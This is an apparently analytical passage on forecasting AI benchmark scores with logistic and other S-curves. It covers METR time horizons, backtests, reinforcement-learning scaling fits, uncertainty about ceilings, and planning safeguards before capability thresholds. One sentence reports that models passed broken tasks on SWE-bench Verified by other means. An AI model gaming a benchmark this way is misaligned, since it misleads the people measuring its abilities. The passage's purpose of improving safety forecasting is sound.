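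A METR researcher replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that some of the shapes might not match the earlier trend. A refit with all the data reduced the differences in score to about 3 points, so the longer record did not show which shape was best. Another weakness is that the model treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The estimate of the past growth rate is therefore fairly secure, although it could still change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

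### What a failed midpoint date leaves open

The single S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours was wrong. Horizons have since gone more than ten times higher, and no plausible change in METR's tasks or scoring explains a gap that large. A higher ceiling is still possible.

If the true ceiling is 1,000 hours, a horizon of 40 hours is 4% of it, so the growth rate is only 4% lower than it would be without a ceiling, and the doubling time is 3.6 months instead of 3.5. METR's estimates of the doubling time since 2023 and since 2024 differ by far more than this. Yet the midpoint of this curve would come around January 2028, only 16 months after GPT-6 Astra. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, it would come about a year later. Today's horizons fit both curves, and they also fit an exponential.

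Whether progress is slowing also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each step represents the same improvement in AI. On a logistic curve measured in hours, the hours gained per year rise until the midpoint, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start, so a forecaster could describe progress before the midpoint as either speeding up or slowing down.

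Better evidence about the next change in the trend would have to come from the causes of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for it at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. This is better evidence against a current slowdown than any curve fitted to the horizons, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

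## What can be forecast before the midpoint, and how should it be reported?

A forecaster who waits for the midpoint may be too late to warn anyone. On a logistic with a ceiling of 100% and k = 2 per year, the score passes any threshold below 50% before the midpoint and passes 60% just ten weeks after it. Sandberg and colleagues call giving up on S-curve forecasts the trivial remedy and think it too strict for practical use. Scientists can ignore a weak signal and wait for more data, but businesses and governments must decide anyway, and an uncertain forecast can still improve their odds of choosing well.

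### Forecasts a few months ahead

Low on the curve, the score s years from now is roughly today's score multiplied by exp(ks), where k is the growth rate. A short forecast therefore depends mainly on k and very little on the ceiling. Errors in k also have a smaller effect over short periods. If the true k is 2.2 and the forecaster uses 2.0, the forecast is 5% too low after three months and 18% too low after a year.

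Early scores contain information about k. In Wagenvoort's simulations, the first 5% of the curve was enough for a nearly unbiased estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* reports that, if the ceiling is known, observations from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve constrain the growth rate and starting value more tightly than the same number of observations spread over the whole curve.

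Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how to put error bars on a forecast that assumes no ceiling. They modeled falling technology costs as an exponential trend with random steps around it, and made forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies. After rescaling, the errors for different technologies and time spans followed a single distribution. In the simplest version of the model, the steps are independent with standard deviation σ, and the trend is estimated from m steps. The forecast error τ steps ahead then has variance σ²(τ + τ²/m). With six past steps, the typical error is 1.1σ one step ahead and 3.5σ six steps ahead.

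Agreement between curves doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, even over a few months. The two-part S-curve model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and METR's exponential agreed until July 2026, but both forecasts were too low because they relied on an outdated growth rate.

### The backtests on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues checked their methods on old data before forecasting. They took 38 models with scores on six suites, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and divided them by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

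| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through a combined score on several suites | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The combined score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of suite scores that captures the most variation among models. Using a measure of general ability as an intermediate step cut the error of a date-based forecast from 12.5 points to 9.5 or 8.2, depending on the measure. Pimpale and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena rating for their published forecasts because nearly every frontier model has one. But the same rating made compute-based forecasts much worse. With so few frontier models, some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance.

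The test periods were also short, some only two months. On a logistic with a ceiling of 100% and k = 2 per year, a score rises by at most about 8 points in two months. A forecast of no change might have done just as well over the shortest periods, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The backtests don't show how well the methods work on a suite where every score so far is below 10%, because models had already partly solved the six suites. They also can't show whether the methods find the right ceiling, because Pimpale and colleagues fixed it at 100% beforehand. The errors are in points, but safety planners need dates. At k = 2, an error of 9.5 points corresponds to a little over two months at a score of 50%, but about six months at 90%.

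### A case where extrapolation worked

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had much more success with S-curves. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. They plotted the pass rate on held-out mathematics problems against computing time C and fitted

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

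Here R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B is the steepness, and Cmid is the computing time at which the model has made half its total gain. Since (Cmid/C)^B equals exp(−B(ln C − ln Cmid)), the curve is a logistic function of log computing time, shifted up to start at R0.

They fitted the curve to the first part of each run, kept training, and found that the later pass rates followed the extrapolated curve closely. The last two columns below show how much of the total gain the model had made by each point, calculated from their published parameters.

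| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extrapolated to (GPU-hours) | Gain made by end of fit | Gain made by end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| Standard run, 8-billion-parameter model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

The data for all three fits ended well past the curve's midpoint. In the largest run, the estimated ceiling was 64.5% when fitted to the first half and 65.5% when fitted to the whole run. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 1.5 points of their average, so Khatri and colleagues use an error margin of 2 points. This is good evidence that an S-curve can describe the last tenth of a training run, but it doesn't test a forecast made before the midpoint.

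Conditions were also unusually favorable. The model, the problems and the grading stayed the same throughout each run, and the researchers knew exactly how much computing time they had used. The largest fit had about 75 points, each based on 1,000 problems answered 16 times. A typical AI test suite has a handful of frontier scores from different developers, who use different training methods and test setups.

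Those differences matter because changing the recipe can move the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, and the larger model reached 71%. Frontier scores over several years come from a long series of such changes, so the early scores may belong to a curve whose ceiling no longer applies. A developer can use this method to predict the final score of a stable training run, but not how well the next recipe will do.

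### Finding the ceiling without the curve

The most useful remedy is to have people check the tasks. If experts show that at least 90 of 100 tasks are solvable as written, the forecaster can limit the ceiling to between 90% and 100% instead of estimating it from early scores. This assumes that the experts are right and that models can't pass broken tasks by other means, which they did on SWE-bench Verified. It also assumes that models will eventually solve every solvable task, though scores could still stall for a long time before then.

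If nobody can check the tasks, a forecaster can start from how scores rose on comparable suites. Wagenvoort and his colleagues took this approach with technologies, and their forecasts from the first 5% of a technology's growth were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, sometimes decades ahead. They still had to widen their ranges somewhat after testing them on past data. A factor of two is a lot for a test score, since with a forecast of 40% the score could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

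Comparable AI suites are also hard to find. The growth rate was nearly 6 per year on FrontierMath Tier 4, partly because its problems were revised, but has been only about 0.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. With a ceiling of 100%, going from 16% to 60% would take four months at the first rate and four years at the second. A list of finished suites is also biased, because it leaves out those on which models are still stuck. Wagenvoort's 120 technologies have the same bias, since he kept only those that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling.

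### Showing what the scores leave open

Fitting several kinds of curve shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of shape. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic in their model with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well. The choice mattered more when Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, which approaches its ceiling without an S-shape, to the first half of their largest run. The model had already made 93% of its gain by the end of that half, but the power law put the ceiling at 100%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's estimate to 74%, while the S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

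The forecaster has to assume that one of the curves is close to the truth. When two curves fit about equally well, reporting both is better than selecting the one with the lowest AIC, as Krakauer did, because their crossing dates can be far apart.

The profile likelihood records how well the curve can fit the scores at each possible ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* explains how to turn this into a range for the ceiling by comparing each fit with the best one using a chi-squared test. For a single parameter, the 95% range contains every ceiling for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit is below 3.84. This requires no outside knowledge of the ceiling, but it assumes that the curve's shape and the size of the noise are right. The cutoff is accurate only with plenty of data, so the range is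 rough when there are only a few scores.

Modis fits several curves and keeps the highest ceiling, usually from a fit that gives recent points more weight, to offset the fits' tendency to flatten too early. This assumes that the fits do err in that direction, and he adds that the forecaster must keep the result "within reason". On a test, the highest reasonable ceiling is the share of tasks that could be solvable. For a given curve shape and the same early scores, a curve with a higher ceiling generally crosses a threshold earlier, so this is the cautious choice when the threshold marks danger. It would be a poor choice for a company deciding when it can rely on AI to do the same tasks.

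### A worked report

Suppose the best scores on a 100-task suite are 5% in January 2026, 9% in July 2026 and 16% in January 2027, and the threshold is 60%. Nobody has checked the tasks. A forecaster fits a logistic for each of four ceilings by drawing a least-squares line through ln(p/(L − p)) over time, where p is the score and L is the ceiling. The forecaster then tries three other curves with a ceiling of 100%.

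| Curve | Ceiling | Score in July 2027 | Score in January 2028 | Crosses 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 24% | 33% | never |
| Logistic | 70% | 26% | 37% | March 2029 |
| Logistic | 85% | 26% | 39% | October 2028 |
| Logistic | 100% | 27% | 41% | August 2028 |
| Exponential up to half the ceiling, then damped | 100% | 29% | 51% | February 2028 |
| Wagenvoort's lopsided S-curve | 100% | 26% | 38% | October 2028 |
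| Gompertz | 100% | 24% | 32% | August 2029 |

Every curve passes within half a point of all three scores. Their forecasts differ by only 5 points for July 2027 but by 19 for January 2028. Profiling the logistic's ceiling doesn't help narrow the forecasts, because even a ceiling of 20% is well inside the 95% range.

When the software fits the ceiling, it gives a single date for reaching 60%, April 2028, but the fitted ceiling is an impossible 261%. If the second model had solved one more task and scored 10%, the fitted ceiling would be 25% and the curve would never reach 60%. If the third model had solved one more task instead, growth would be faster than exponential and no logistic would fit exactly.

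Sampling error matters too. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 10 points for the July 2027 score and about ten months for the August 2028 crossing date. A suite of 1,000 tasks would reduce these to about 3 points and three months, but the rows of the table would still disagree. The forecaster could report all this in a few lines:

We expect a score of about 27% in July 2027, with a standard error of 10 points. If every task is solvable and growth is logistic, the score will cross 60% around August 2028, with a standard error of ten months. Other curve shapes give dates from February 2028 to August 2029. With a ceiling of 70%, a logistic curve crosses 60% in March 2029, and with a ceiling of 50% the score never reaches 60%. We cannot tell from the scores so far which ceiling is right.

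If an audit then showed that at least 85 tasks were solvable, the forecaster could drop the two lowest ceilings, and "never" with them.

Wagenvoort and his colleagues reported a solar power forecast in a similar way. They fixed the ceiling at different values and calculated the chance of meeting each target in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario on time. Solar power would probably miss the targets if its ceiling was below 25 terawatts and meet them early if it was higher. Readers who disagree about the ceiling can still use such a forecast.

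The report should also name the version of the suite and the test setup. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) argues that a dated forecast makes a claim about a particular version of a measuring system as well as about a curve. He compared the horizons of seven AI systems on METR's old and enlarged task suites. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.2 times as steeply as the old ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who joins the two records with a constant adjustment will therefore mistake part of the effect of changing suites for faster progress. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found that a constant shift roughly worked in log-odds but not in raw points. Both samples are small, but they show that the choice of scale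 can matter when joining two versions of a test.

### Keeping the old forecasts

Suppose the next model, in July 2027, scores 21%. That is 6 points below the forecast, well within the standard error. The table shows what the forecaster would have published at each refit.

| Refit | Latest score | Fitted ceiling | Crossing date with fitted ceiling | Crossing date with ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
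| July 2026 | 9% | needs a third score | – | August 2028 |
| January 2027 | 16% | 261% | April 2028 | August 2028 |
| July 2027 | 21% | about 27% | never | December 2028 |

The full table shows that one unremarkable score moved the fitted ceiling from 261% to 27%, so neither figure deserves much trust. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that progress was ending. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the date moved by only four months. This date is more stable but not necessarily right, since a wrong ceiling can also give steady dates.

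Old forecasts can also reveal bias. The fitted midpoint in the simulated epidemic of Sandberg and colleagues kept moving later, which nobody could have seen from a single fit. If a test's predicted crossing date slips by six months at every half-yearly refit, the forecaster has learned almost nothing about when the crossing will come. If the actual scores keep falling outside the stated ranges, the ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond could measure how errors grow with time because they had forecasts for many technologies to compare with the outcomes. AI forecasters could build a similar record by publishing each forecast with its date, data and assumptions, and leaving it unchanged when they make a new one.

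### Planning for a threshold

In the last refit, the fitted plateau of 27% is far below the threshold of 60%, but the scores don't rule out a ceiling of 100%. A developer therefore shouldn't decide against preparing safeguards based on the fitted plateau alone. The decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Let c be the burden of preparing, D the harm from being caught unprepared, measured on the same scale, and P the chance of crossing the threshold. Preparing is worthwhile when P·D exceeds c. If D is 20 times c, the developer should prepare unless the chance of a crossing is below 5%.

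A fitted plateau can't justify that much confidence. Sandberg and colleagues describe a standard prior for someone who knows only the current level, y. Under this prior, the ceiling exceeds x with probability y/x, so the median ceiling is 2y. For a current score of 21%, the prior truncated at the maximum score of 100% still gives an 18% chance that the ceiling is above 60%. That chance should be higher if the tasks look solvable.

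Developers can instead start preparations when the score reaches a set level. Suppose that safeguards take six months to build and are needed by the time the score crosses 60%. With a ceiling of 100% and the growth rate of 1.3 per year from the worked report, the score would be about 44% six months before that point. If growth turned out to be twice as fast, it would be 29%. Starting work at 29% leaves enough time in both cases, without a forecast of the ceiling or the midpoint. This fails if one new model jumps from below 29% to above 60%, as happened on FrontierCyber's easy tasks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer can reduce that risk by testing models during training and starting the slowest preparations earlier.
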